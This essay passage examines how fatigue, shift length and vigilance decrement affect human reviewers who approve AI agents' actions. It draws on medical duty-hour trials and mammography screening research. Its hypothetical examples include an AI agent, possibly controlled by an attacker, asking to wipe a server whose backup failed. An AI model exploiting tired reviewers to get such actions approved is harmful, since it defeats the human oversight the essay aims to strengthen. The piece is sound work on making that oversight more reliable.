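Too little time off between shifts may matter as much as the shifts themselves. *Associations between shift work characteristics and work-related accidents and dozing off* (2026), a study of healthcare workers, found that short gaps between shifts, long shifts and sleepiness during night work were all more strongly linked to accidents than the number of day or evening shifts was. The workers reported their accidents from memory, and the study could not establish cause and effect. Still, a reviewer who leaves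 at midnight and returns at seven has little chance to recover, and such schedules are tempting in an emergency.

The most famous examples of fatigue at work come from control rooms. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession* lists the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl among the disasters that investigators have partly attributed to long hours at night. Such cases show how much damage an operator's mistake can do, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the nights on which equally tired operators made the right decision.

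### Slips of attention and errors of judgement

A reviewer can approve a harmful action because they missed something, or because they noticed it and drew the wrong conclusion. Sleep loss has a well-established effect on noticing, but its effect on reasoning is less certain.

Lim and Dinges, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, combined 70 papers on people who had gone up to 48 hours without sleep. They measured each effect in standard deviations so that they could compare different tests. Lapses on simple attention tests increased by 0.76 standard deviations. Accuracy fell by 0.56 on working memory tests and by 0.48 on harder attention tests. On reasoning tests it fell by only 0.13, which might be due to chance.

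One explanation is that an interesting problem helps keep a tired person engaged, while they have to force themselves to concentrate on a monotonous one. Barger's interns fit this pattern. In months with five or more extended shifts, their odds of falling asleep at least once were 4.3 times as high in lectures but only 1.4 times as high during surgery. Reviewing a queue of near-identical approval requests is probably more like sitting through a lecture than taking part in surgery.

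During a crisis, people are more likely to sleep too little for weeks than to go two days without sleep. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* tested both kinds of sleep loss and found that each impaired sustained attention more than working memory.

Lim and Dinges provide only limited evidence on how a sleepless night affects judgement. They had relatively few reasoning tests to work with, and they left out experiments on decision-making because these were too varied to combine. Researchers at Washington State University have since simulated decisions in which the circumstances change partway through. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports that their sleep-deprived volunteers had trouble using feedback, even when they wanted to make the right choice. An analyst in this state might keep approving steps in a containment plan after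 new evidence showed that the intruder was elsewhere.

Approving AI actions also requires people to interrupt a habit. Choong, Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control*, reviewed 24 studies with a total of 712 healthy adults. Most of the studies used a "go/no-go" test, in which a person typically presses a button as fast as possible for the letters A, B, C and D but must hold back when an X appears. Sleep loss worsened people's ability to hold back by about 0.48 standard deviations. A reviewer who has approved thirty harmless reinstalls and then gets the request to wipe db-04 is in a similar position. The reviewer's task is harder than spotting an X, though, because the request doesn't show that db-04's last backup failed.

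Slips and errors of judgement are hard to separate in real work. Landrigan and colleagues counted as diagnostic errors one intern's getting a patient's fluid balance wrong by a factor of 100 and another's failure to check laboratory results for 36 hours. Both sound more like lapses of attention than failures of medical reasoning. Forgetting to look up the backup of db-04 would be the same kind of lapse, whereas deciding whether an unfamiliar command is worth the risk during an attack takes judgement.

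Tired people can compensate to some extent. In simulations of industrial process control, operators who have been awake for more than 20 hours sometimes check an automated aid's advice more carefully than they do by day, but do worse on secondary tasks. A reviewer with a short queue might be able to do the same, but one with 24 seconds for each request has much less time for extra care.

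## Do shorter shifts reduce errors? The disputed trials

Randomised trials give conflicting evidence on whether shorter shifts make patients safer. Landrigan's Boston experiment found fewer serious errors, while two national trials found no clear difference in deaths or complications. A later trial in six children's intensive care units found more errors on the shorter shifts. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each trial measured and whether hospitals added staff when they cut hours.

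### The 16-hour limit and its reversal

In 2003 the ACGME, the accrediting body, set limits for residents in every specialty. According to *Perceptions of the 2011 ACGME duty hour requirements among residents*, they could work at most an average of 80 hours a week and 24 hours in a row, plus up to six more hours to hand over patients.

In 2008 the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, recommended that residents work no more than 16 hours without sleep. The ACGME adopted this limit in 2011, but only for first-year residents. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* that the ACGME also left out firm workload limits and funding for extra staff. In 2017 it again let all residents work 24 to 28 hours in a row. The FIRST trial in surgery had reported by then, but iCOMPARE's results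 on patient deaths came out two years later.

The 16-hour limit does not seem to have returned in the United States. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency on patients*, still describe it as rescinded. Elsewhere the trend is towards shorter hours. European law limits doctors to an average of 48 hours a week, and some Israeli hospitals recently cut residents' shifts from 26 hours to 19.

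### Two national trials of flexible rules

FIRST and iCOMPARE compared "standard" rules, which included the 16-hour limit for first-year residents, with "flexible" rules that dropped the limits on shift length and the minimum time off between shifts. FIRST randomly assigned 117 general surgery programmes to either set of rules for the 2014–2015 academic year. Among 138,691 patients, the flexible rules did not increase the rate of death or serious complications within 30 days of surgery.

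This result may be weak evidence about tired first-year residents, because most of them spend only a minority of their time in the operating room, as Landrigan and colleagues note. FIRST also let each hospital arrange its own shifts and did not record how many patients each resident had.

iCOMPARE ran a similar comparison in 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015–2016, with funding from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and the ACGME. Shea and colleagues describe its main measure, the change in 30-day mortality from the year before the trial to the trial year. It covered patients on Medicare who had any of several diagnoses chosen in advance.

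| Rules | 30-day mortality, year before | 30-day mortality, trial year | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible (longer shifts allowed) | 12.6% | 12.5% | −0.1 |
| Standard (16-hour limit) | 12.7% | 12.2% | −0.5 |

Mortality fell in both groups of the iCOMPARE trial, but by 0.4 percentage points less under the flexible rules. The investigators still concluded that the flexible rules were noninferior, meaning that they were not worse than the standard rules by more than a margin set in advance.

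An ordinary trial looks for evidence of a difference. If it finds none, there may be no difference, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. A noninferiority trial instead tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a chosen amount, called the margin. The new arrangement passes if

estimated difference + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left-hand side is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest harm still compatible with the data. iCOMPARE's margin was 1 percentage point, or ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The upper limit was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules passed narrowly.

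Passing does not mean that the rules made no difference. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.32 points, which gives an ordinary 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.0. The flexible rules might therefore have prevented two deaths per 1,000 patients or caused ten. (These limits are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.)

In the same figures, mortality fell more under the standard rules, whereas it should have fallen less if the 16-hour limit had caused deaths, for instance through extra handovers. The one-sided confidence bound on any increase in mortality from that limit is only about 0.1 percentage points. iCOMPARE is therefore better evidence that the 16-hour limit did not raise mortality than that longer shifts did not raise it.

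In an editorial published with the results, Lisa Rosenbaum and Daniela Lamas wrote that they could "confidently say" that flexible hours within the 80-hour limit do not increase mortality, Emery reported for Reuters Health. The trial supports only the weaker claim that any increase was probably less than one percentage point.

### The dispute over iCOMPARE's margin

A margin of one percentage point allows a relative increase in deaths of 8%, from a base of about 12.5%. Hopkins and Secrest (2019), in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, calculate that this margin would have permitted 2,646 additional deaths in the trial, or nearly 80,000 a year across the United States. These figures are the harm the test could have tolerated, not estimates of how many people died because of longer shifts.

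Landrigan and Czeisler made their case in a letter to the journal that published iCOMPARE, and in 2020 they still thought the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, was too low. If flexible rules had raised mortality by half a percentage point, or five extra deaths per 1,000 patients, an ordinary test with iCOMPARE's standard error would have detected the increase only about a third of the time.

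A half-point rise in mortality is important even if a narrower margin was impractical, as the trial's defenders can reasonably argue. Halving the margin would have required about four times as many programmes, or roughly 250, to keep the same chance of passing. The defenders can also point out that the results were broadly similar after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

On iCOMPARE's secondary measures, the flexible rules passed the noninferiority test for readmissions within seven days, but not for readmissions within 30 days or for unusually long hospital stays. Failing the test means that the trial couldn't rule out harm beyond the margin, not that it showed patients did worse.

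Hopkins and Secrest make two other criticisms, which would apply even if the margin had been narrower. First, the trial compared rules rather than actual schedules. Programmes under flexible rules could use 28-hour shifts but didn't have to, few did so extensively, and total working hours were about the same in both groups. iCOMPARE therefore didn't test what happens when a hospital puts most of its residents on 28-hour shifts.

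Their second criticism is that deaths are too remote from a first-year resident's mistakes to be a good measure of them. Senior residents, supervising doctors, pharmacists and nurses all see a resident's orders and can stop a bad one. Mortality could stay flat even if residents made more errors, as long as these colleagues caught the extra ones. A flat death rate in hospitals is therefore weak evidence that long shifts are safe for reviewers who work without such colleagues.

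A security team could run its own noninferiority test using planted test cases. Suppose its reviewers catch 80% of them, and the team would accept longer shifts if the catch rate fell by no more than five percentage points. If longer shifts made no difference, the team would need about 800 planted cases on each schedule for an 80% chance of passing. Few teams could manage this during a crisis, so most would need to run the test beforehand.

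### How much the flexible rules changed sleep

A trial of flexible rules can show the effect of lost sleep only if interns sleep less under them. In *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine*, Basner, Asch and colleagues (2019) used wrist motion sensors to track the sleep of 398 interns at 12 iCOMPARE programmes for 14 days. Interns averaged 6.85 hours of sleep per 24 hours under flexible rules and 7.03 hours under standard rules. The difference of 11 minutes a day was within the margin of half an hour.

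The interns also took a reaction-time test on a smartphone. Those under standard rules did better, and the flexible rules did not pass the noninferiority test for alertness. This leaves open whether the flexible rules made interns less alert by an amount that matters.

Eleven minutes a day is about 1.3 hours a week, compared with 5.8 hours in the Boston experiment. iCOMPARE therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people lose a lot of sleep. An average can also hide bad nights, since an intern who stays up one night and sleeps late after the next may average the same amount of sleep as one who sleeps seven hours every night.

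### More errors on shorter shifts

Landrigan, Czeisler and their colleagues designed another trial, ROSTERS, to count errors directly. It ran from July 2013 to March 2017 in six paediatric intensive care units across the United States. The residents were in at least their second year, so the ACGME's 16-hour limit did not apply to them.

ROSTERS used a crossover design, in which every unit tried both schedules. Each unit had four months to get used to one schedule, followed by eight months of data collection, and then did the same with the other. Because each schedule ran for twelve months, the researchers could compare each unit with itself at the same time of year. They randomly chose which unit in each pair began with which schedule.

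On the traditional schedule, residents worked extended shifts and stayed overnight every fourth or fifth night. On the new schedule, no shift exceeded 16 hours. A resident typically worked one night, had about 24 hours off and then worked two or three day shifts.

The researchers detected and classified serious errors much as they had in Boston, this time with 72,102 hours of direct observation.

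| Measure | Traditional schedule | Schedule without extended shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors by residents, per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| Serious errors in the whole unit, per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |
| Residents' working hours per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Residents' sleep per week (hours) | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| 24-hour periods with under four hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |

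Residents slept more on the new schedule and did better on tests of alertness, but they made more serious errors. The raw rate was 23% higher, and after adjustment for differences between sites and periods, the relative risk was 1.53 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). Since the residents were better rested, greater fatigue is unlikely to explain the increase.

Subtracting the residents' errors from the whole-unit total suggests that errors not involving residents rose by about 60%, from 52.5 to 84.2 per 1,000 patient-days, although ROSTERS changed only the residents' schedules. Overstretched residents may have passed work on to nurses and senior doctors. Alternatively, the observers may have caught a larger share of errors in one period than in the other. They knew which schedule they were watching, but the researchers had expected shorter shifts to reduce errors, so any bias from that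 expectation would probably have made shorter shifts look better.

The effect also varied widely between hospitals. Errors increased at three sites, with adjusted relative risks of 1.51, 2.38 and 5.90, and did not clearly change at two others. At the remaining site, errors fell by about three quarters (relative risk 0.24). An organisation that copied the new schedule could not have predicted its own result from the average.

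### Did workload cause the extra errors?

The researchers' preferred explanation is that residents had too many patients. When a hospital cuts residents' hours without hiring more of them, fewer are on duty at a time. The number of patients per resident rose by 31% on the new schedule. In the Boston experiment, by contrast, the hospital added a fourth intern to keep the workload constant.

The pattern across sites supports the workload explanation. Errors increased only in the three units that had the most patients per resident before the change, and fell only in the unit that had the fewest. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Czeisler says that residents at one site started with four or five patients each, while those at another already had ten. He thinks adding more patients pushed the busiest units to a breaking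 point.

If workload were unrelated to the results, the six sites would fall into exactly this order by chance once in 60 times. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the researchers spent a year looking for an explanation after seeing the results, and anyone who checks enough possible causes across six hospitals will probably find one that fits.

They also tried to remove the effect of workload statistically. The answer depended heavily on how they put workload into the model.

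| Treatment of workload | Relative risk of a serious error on shorter shifts |
|---|---|
| Left out (main analysis) | 1.53 |
| Included as a smooth curve | 0.54 |
| Included as four bands | 0.74 |
| Included as three bands | 1.32 |

Adjusting for workload with a smooth curve suggests that shorter shifts nearly halved errors, but adjusting with three workload bands suggests that they increased errors by about a third. Czeisler told the hospital's news service that adjusting for workload turned the result into a 50% reduction, which matches only the most favourable version of the analysis. In the published paper, Landrigan and colleagues describe the model as unstable and the workload findings as exploratory.

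The instability isn't surprising, because the analysis had only 12 workload figures, one average for each site on each schedule. Workload and shift length changed at the same time within each hospital, so the model could separate their effects only by comparing hospitals where workload rose a lot with those where it rose less, and there were only six hospitals. The effect of the schedule also seemed to vary with workload, and if it did, no single adjusted figure describes it well.

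Handovers are the main rival explanation. They rose by about 25% at all six sites, including the one where errors fell sharply, so their number alone can't explain why the sites differed. Differences in handover quality might explain it. A resident with ten patients has less time to explain each one to the next shift than a resident with five, so extra handovers could do more damage in a busy unit. The researchers found no obvious link between the sites' handover procedures and their results, but six sites are too few to rule one out.

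The main, unadjusted relative risk of 1.53 estimates what happened when these hospitals shortened shifts with the staff they had. The adjusted figures are meant to estimate what would have happened if the hospitals had also prevented the rise in workload. A security team with no spare analysts would probably be unable to prevent that rise, so it has more reason to worry about the unadjusted result.

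For example, suppose the team replaces two 12-hour shifts with three eight-hour shifts and hires nobody. A third fewer reviewers will be on duty at any time, so a reviewer who had 96 seconds per request will now have 64.

### A smaller trial and later reviews

Parshuram and colleagues (2015) compared schedules with 12-, 16- and 24-hour overnight duties in Canadian intensive care units. Residents on the 12-hour schedule worked three or four nights in a row, then had 72 hours off, while those on the 24-hour schedule went home for a day after each shift. *Comparative Efficacy of Interventions for Burnout in Physician Residents* lists 17 residents on the 12-hour schedule and 15 on the 24-hour one, each for four weeks.

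*Formal guidelines from an expert panel* (Terzi, Thiery and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care, did not differ clearly between the three schedules. *Enhancing wellbeing in medical practice* reports that shorter duties did not significantly reduce residents' sleepiness or burnout either. The trial included so few residents that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Adverse events also include injuries that nobody could have prevented, so they are only a rough measure of residents' mistakes. Still, the result suggests that several 12-hour nights in a row may not leave people much better rested than occasional 24-hour shifts.

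The review by Daitch and colleagues combines 108 studies, but only eight were randomised trials. Its findings on mortality depend on which studies are counted. In the randomised trials, the relative risk of death was 1.02, practically no difference. In studies of shifts of 16 hours or less, most of them not randomised, the odds of death were 16% lower with shorter shifts.

The randomised result deserves more trust. Many of the other studies compared death rates before and after a rule change, and the review had to use their raw figures without adjusting for other changes. In iCOMPARE's standard group, mortality fell from 12.7% to 12.2% in a year although the rules stayed the same. In a simple before-and-after study, a fall like that could have been mistaken for the effect of a new rule. When Daitch and colleagues excluded studies that ran for more than five years, the apparent benefit outside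 surgery disappeared.

They also found no clear effect on complications or adverse events. They concluded overall that shorter shifts improve residents' satisfaction and work-life balance while patient safety stays about the same. But the studies' results vary widely and many have a high risk of bias, so "about the same" may hide benefits in some hospitals and harm in others, as happened in ROSTERS.

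Terzi and colleagues are more confident. Their guidelines for French intensive care doctors recommend at most 16 consecutive hours of work and rate the supporting evidence as high, the only one of their 22 recommendations to get that rating. The rating seems too generous if the aim is to protect patients, given the results of ROSTERS and Parshuram's trial. But the guidelines also aim to improve doctors' quality of life, for which the case is stronger. They also suggest a maximum of six intensive care beds per doctor during the day, which would guard against the rise in workload that occurred in ROSTERS.

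### Why the trials disagree

The differences in design explain much of the apparent contradiction. The table leaves out Parshuram's trial, which was much smaller than the national trials and ROSTERS.

| Trial | Main outcome | Result with shorter shifts | Extra sleep per week | Staffing | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (2004) | Serious errors by interns | Fewer errors | 5.8 hours | One intern added | More |
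| FIRST (2016) | Death or serious complications | No clear difference | No direct measurement | Left to each programme | Not standardised |
| iCOMPARE (2019) | Death within 30 days | No clear difference | About 1.3 hours | Left to each programme | Not standardised |
| ROSTERS (2020) | Serious errors by residents | More errors | 3.8 hours | Patients per resident rose 31% | About 25% more |

The choice of outcome matters most for FIRST and iCOMPARE, because both counted events that happen after many people have had a chance to correct a resident's mistake. iCOMPARE also barely changed how much residents slept. The two trials' results could therefore be right even if long shifts cause many more errors.

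Boston and ROSTERS both counted serious errors and gave residents more sleep, so neither the outcome measured nor sleep can explain why the trials disagree. Handovers also increased in both. The clearest remaining difference is staffing, though it isn't the only one. Boston involved first-year residents treating adults in one hospital, while ROSTERS involved more experienced residents treating children in six.

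None of these trials varied shift length and staffing separately. A trial could settle the question by comparing units that shorten shifts and add staff, units that shorten shifts without adding staff, and units that add staff but keep the long shifts.

### What each position can fairly claim

The evidence supports Landrigan and Czeisler's view that well-designed shorter shifts give people more sleep and better alertness, and errors fell in the one trial that clearly added staff. Doctors benefit too. Daitch and colleagues cite a study by Weaver and colleagues in which first-year residents had 24% fewer car crashes after the 2011 reform. But the evidence doesn't show that a limit on hours makes patients safer by itself. ROSTERS is direct evidence against this, and its researchers had expected the limit to help. For AI oversight, the trials support shorter shifts mainly where an organisation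 can also keep each reviewer's queue from growing.

Bilimoria and Asch can reasonably claim that giving programmes more freedom over shifts did not cause a large rise in deaths or complications in hospitals that kept a weekly limit on hours and close supervision. ROSTERS also supports their broader warning that a rule meant to reduce fatigue can make care worse. But the trials don't show that a 28-hour shift is harmless, or that handovers explain why shorter shifts sometimes fail. They are a poor basis for having a reviewer who can wipe servers work alone for 28 hours.

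These trials support Anthropic and Turan only indirectly, because none of them tested automation. If workload did cause the extra errors in ROSTERS, an organisation that shortens shifts might avoid the same problem by sending reviewers fewer requests instead of hiring more reviewers. But a resident's patients need continuing care, whereas many approval requests take seconds, so the ROSTERS figures can't show how many requests a reviewer can safely handle.

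## Does accuracy fall within a single session?

A short shift can contain hours of unbroken work, so even a well-slept reviewer might become less accurate between breaks. In laboratory experiments, people usually detect fewer rare signals as a session goes on. In studies of millions of real breast-screening decisions, readers mainly become less willing to flag a mammogram as suspicious, and any drop in the number of cancers they find seems small.

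### Watching radar screens and clocks

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare jumps of two positions instead of one. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

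Mackworth recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes, and similar limits are still used. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites rules that give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes.

Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline among Mackworth's observers, but urging them to pay attention made no difference. Telling reviewers to concentrate harder probably won't achieve much either.

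In the clock test, the hand's jump was over in an instant, so an observer who looked away missed it, whereas a request to approve an AI action stays on the screen until someone answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the early experiments that detection does not fall over time when the signal stays visible.

### Depleted attention or a stricter threshold

One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that monitoring uses up attention faster than the mind can restore it. People then become worse at telling signals from noise, so d′ falls. The other explanation is that people learn how rare signals are and start to demand more evidence before reporting one, which raises their decision threshold but leaves d′ unchanged.

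Demanding more evidence can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm after seeing the evidence = odds of harm before × strength of the evidence

A reviewer who has just seen hundreds of harmless requests might approve one that they would have refused at the start of the session, because they now expect harmful requests to be rare. Suppose a request contains a warning sign that is 50 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. The probability that the request is harmful is about 98% if half of all requests are harmful, but only about 5% if one in 1,000 is. However, the past few hours may be a poor guide to the next request, for example if an attacker has just gained control of the agent.

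Psychologists have argued about the two explanations since the 1960s. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies in which d′ fell by an average of about 0.7 standard deviations over a session. But participants in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms, which makes d′ hard to measure. When false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter threshold can lower only the catch rate, so the calculated d′ falls even if the participant's ability hasn't changed. Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this objection in 2016, and Fraulini examined it in a 2017 reply, *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*.

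Studies using newer methods disagree on whether ability declines within a session. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tested 99 young adults and found evidence of stricter thresholds, reduced ability and moments of complete inattention. Using a similar analysis, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, found changes in threshold and inattention, but no loss of ability. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attribute the decline to a change in threshold. On balance, recent evidence supports a stricter threshold and occasional lapses more than a steady loss of ability.

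Most of these tasks involve spotting a small visual difference, while a reviewer has to interpret what a command will do. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* covers a monitoring task that relies more on thinking than on eyesight. Participants' attention lapsed more often over time, but the lapses had only a modest effect on their answers.

### Missing what rarely appears

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked at rows of six discs and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When such rows were more common, people caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms.

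Taylor-Phillips and colleagues draw on a model in which people looking for a rare target need more evidence before they report it and also stop searching sooner. For someone approving AI actions, stopping early may be the worse effect. A reviewer who has checked the backups of thirty servers and found nothing wrong may not check those of server db-04 at all. Changing how much evidence the reviewer needs to report a problem would not help then, because the reviewer would never see the evidence.

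Airport screeners rarely encounter weapons, and in an undercover operation in the US they missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Nobody tested the same screeners on bags in which weapons were common, so it's unclear how much rarity contributed to the misses.

A separate field study of 22 baggage screeners compared some who worked for 20 minutes with others who could work for up to an hour and choose when to take a break. The two groups detected similar shares of the simulated weapons, though with so few screeners the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, which suggests that an hour of reviewing may be harmless on a quiet day but not during a surge.

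### The CO-OPS trial

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest test of a vigilance decrement in real work, the CO-OPS trial in English breast screening. The trial included 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Screening finds cancer in roughly nine women per 1,000, which makes it about as rare as harmful actions were in the earlier example of 1,000 requests.

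Two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work in batches, which had a median size of 35 women in the trial. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides.

Normally both readers go through a batch in the same order. If their vigilance declines, both are at their worst for the same women, those at the end of the batch. The researchers randomly chose batches in which the second reader would use the opposite order, so that each reader started with the women the other saw last. If vigilance declined, the fresher reader should have noticed cancers the other missed, so the two should have disagreed more often and found more cancers overall.

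| Outcome | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% (5,272 of 596,642) | 0.87% (5,212 of 597,505) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no clear difference to detection rates. At most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which could have hidden an effect. But the rates for the two orders were also close, at 0.88% and 0.87%, at the 16 centres whose systems concealed the first reader's decision.

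The trial rules out a gain as large as the one extra cancer per 2,000 women that the researchers had hoped to find. It is much less informative about individual readers, because the second reader makes up for many of the first reader's mistakes whether they read the batch in the same order or opposite orders. Suppose each reader misses 10% of cancers at the start of a batch, rising steadily to 30% by the end. If they miss cancers independently, both miss 4.3% of cancers when they read in the same order and 3.7% in opposite orders. Reversing one reader's order would then find only about six more cancers per 100,000 women, far too few for even this trial to detect.

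The better evidence comes from an analysis that followed individual readers through a batch, which the researchers added after seeing the main results. The odds that the first reader detected a cancer were practically the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). But recalls fell from 6.4% of women to 4.6%, so readers raised fewer false alarms without clearly missing more cancers.

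### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Forty mammograms take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, so accuracy might have declined later. In a 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's data to follow readers who went through several batches in a row. They counted any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break and examined readings for up to 200 women after each break, about two hours' work for a typical reader.

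Recalls fell from 4.66% of women at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th case, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The researchers found no significant change in cancer detection. They recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without a break if they wish.

A small decline is quite possible, because the result is less precise than "no change" suggests. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

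Screening data from Norway show a small decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists. The raw decline was larger, from 93.2% of cancers caught among the first three women in a session to 83.7% after the 66th. But staff sometimes told radiologists about suspicious cases, and the radiologists probably read those first, so the researchers left out the first three readings. They also adjusted for the time of day and the day of the week. The table adds d′ and the decision threshold, c, calculated from their adjusted figures.

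| Position in session | Cancers caught | Healthy women flagged | Ability (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |

By the 200th woman, the share of cancers the radiologists caught had fallen by about four percentage points, mostly because they had become more reluctant to flag anything. Their ability to tell which women had cancer barely changed. The catch rates are somewhat too high throughout because they leave out cancers that both radiologists missed. The number of cancers found per 1,000 readings fell by about 10%, which is close to the English estimate. The two studies may have measured much the same effect, though it was distinguishable from chance only in the Norwegian one.

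Whether such a shift is bad depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If reviewers of 1,000 AI requests, 10 of them harmful, changed in the same way, they would let through about 0.4 more harmful actions and stop about 14 fewer harmless ones. The shift makes things worse overall if letting a harmful action through does more than about 36 times as much damage as stopping a harmless one, which is probably true of wiping a hospital's medication server.

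On this account, breaks partly reset readers' threshold for recall rather than simply restoring their accuracy. In the English data, readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of the working day. Their threshold rose as they worked, and a break of at least 20 minutes brought the recall rate back up only to 4.7%. A reviewer of AI actions might likewise return from a break more suspicious, and refuse more harmless actions as well as a few more harmful ones.

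Both studies also let readers decide when to stop. Readers who felt their concentration slipping may have taken a break before their accuracy dropped, so the results don't show that it would be safe to make someone review 200 cases in a row.

### Test sets and image labels

Other studies seem to show much larger declines, but they are weaker evidence. Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations*, compared 197 radiologists who read sets of test mammograms at different hours. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases between 8 and 10 a.m., 71.7% between 10 a.m. and noon, 81.4% in mid-afternoon and 74.0% after 4 p.m.

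These radiologists raised more false alarms, but their ability to find cancers did not clearly change with the time of day. The study also compared different people, and it measured the time of day instead of the time since their last break. A third of the test cases were cancers, so the radiologists had good reason to be suspicious, unlike readers in real screening. AuntMinnie's *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls* describes a similar pattern in practice, in which less experienced radiologists made more false-positive recalls later in the day. In both studies, tired readers may have compensated by being more cautious.

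Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, found a sharper decline among some image labellers. To get realistic examples of changing accuracy for testing software that adapts to a tiring expert, they looked at 2,571 online workers, each of whom sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as aeroplane, cat and truck. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 pictures and the second. Nine of these had passed the attention checks scattered through the session, so they had not just been clicking at random.

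The researchers picked out nine of the 2,571 workers (about 0.35%) because their accuracy had dropped. This overstates the effect, because it favours people who happened to do well in the first half and badly in the second. Even a worker with a constant 80% chance of getting each picture right would show a drop this large about 3% of the time, and an equally large improvement just as often. Estimating the typical change would require averaging over all 2,571 workers, including those who improved.

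Chance doesn't explain every case. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse, while other workers kept labeling the same pictures correctly. Another worker's accuracy briefly dropped to about 15% before fully recovering. These examples suggest that a few people can fail badly mid-session even if the average hardly moves, so a team with only three reviewers on duty can't rely on the average.

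### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row pushes people towards the easiest or safest choice. The best-known evidence comes from a study of Israeli parole judges, who granted fewer requests as a session went on and more again after a meal break. Refusing parole is the safe choice because it leaves things as they are.

Critics point out that the cases did not come up in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole anyway, tended to appear towards the end of a session. Judges may also have avoided starting a complicated case just before a break. If granting parole takes longer than refusing it, this would leave more refusals among the last cases before a break even if the judges weren't tired.

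Studies of medical decisions give little support to the idea that accuracy falls within a single session. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, examined 35,004 reports by 26 radiologists. The radiologists' suspicion scores rose by 0.005 points per hour on a five-point scale, or 0.05 points over ten hours, and differences between morning and afternoon patients could account for the rise. A large field study of healthcare decisions in *Communications Psychology* (2025) found no evidence of decision fatigue.

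If decision fatigue exists, its effect on AI oversight would depend on whether approving or refusing takes less effort. A reviewer who can approve with one click but has to justify every refusal in writing would probably approve more often as the session went on. Approval fatigue could have the same effect, so a rise in approvals late in a session would not show which one caused it.

### What protected the mammography readers

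The mammography readers worked under conditions that many reviewers of AI actions lack.

| Condition | English mammography readers | Reviewers of AI actions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Accreditation and at least 5,000 cases a year | Depends on the employer |
| Pace and breaks | Largely their own choice | Their own choice on quiet days, but less so in a surge |
| Second opinion | Two readers for every woman | Often only one reviewer |
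| Feedback | Regular audits, an annual test set and monthly reviews of missed cancers | Little, unless the team plants test cases |
| Evidence | Visible in the image for as long as they look | Often in logs or backups that the request doesn't show |

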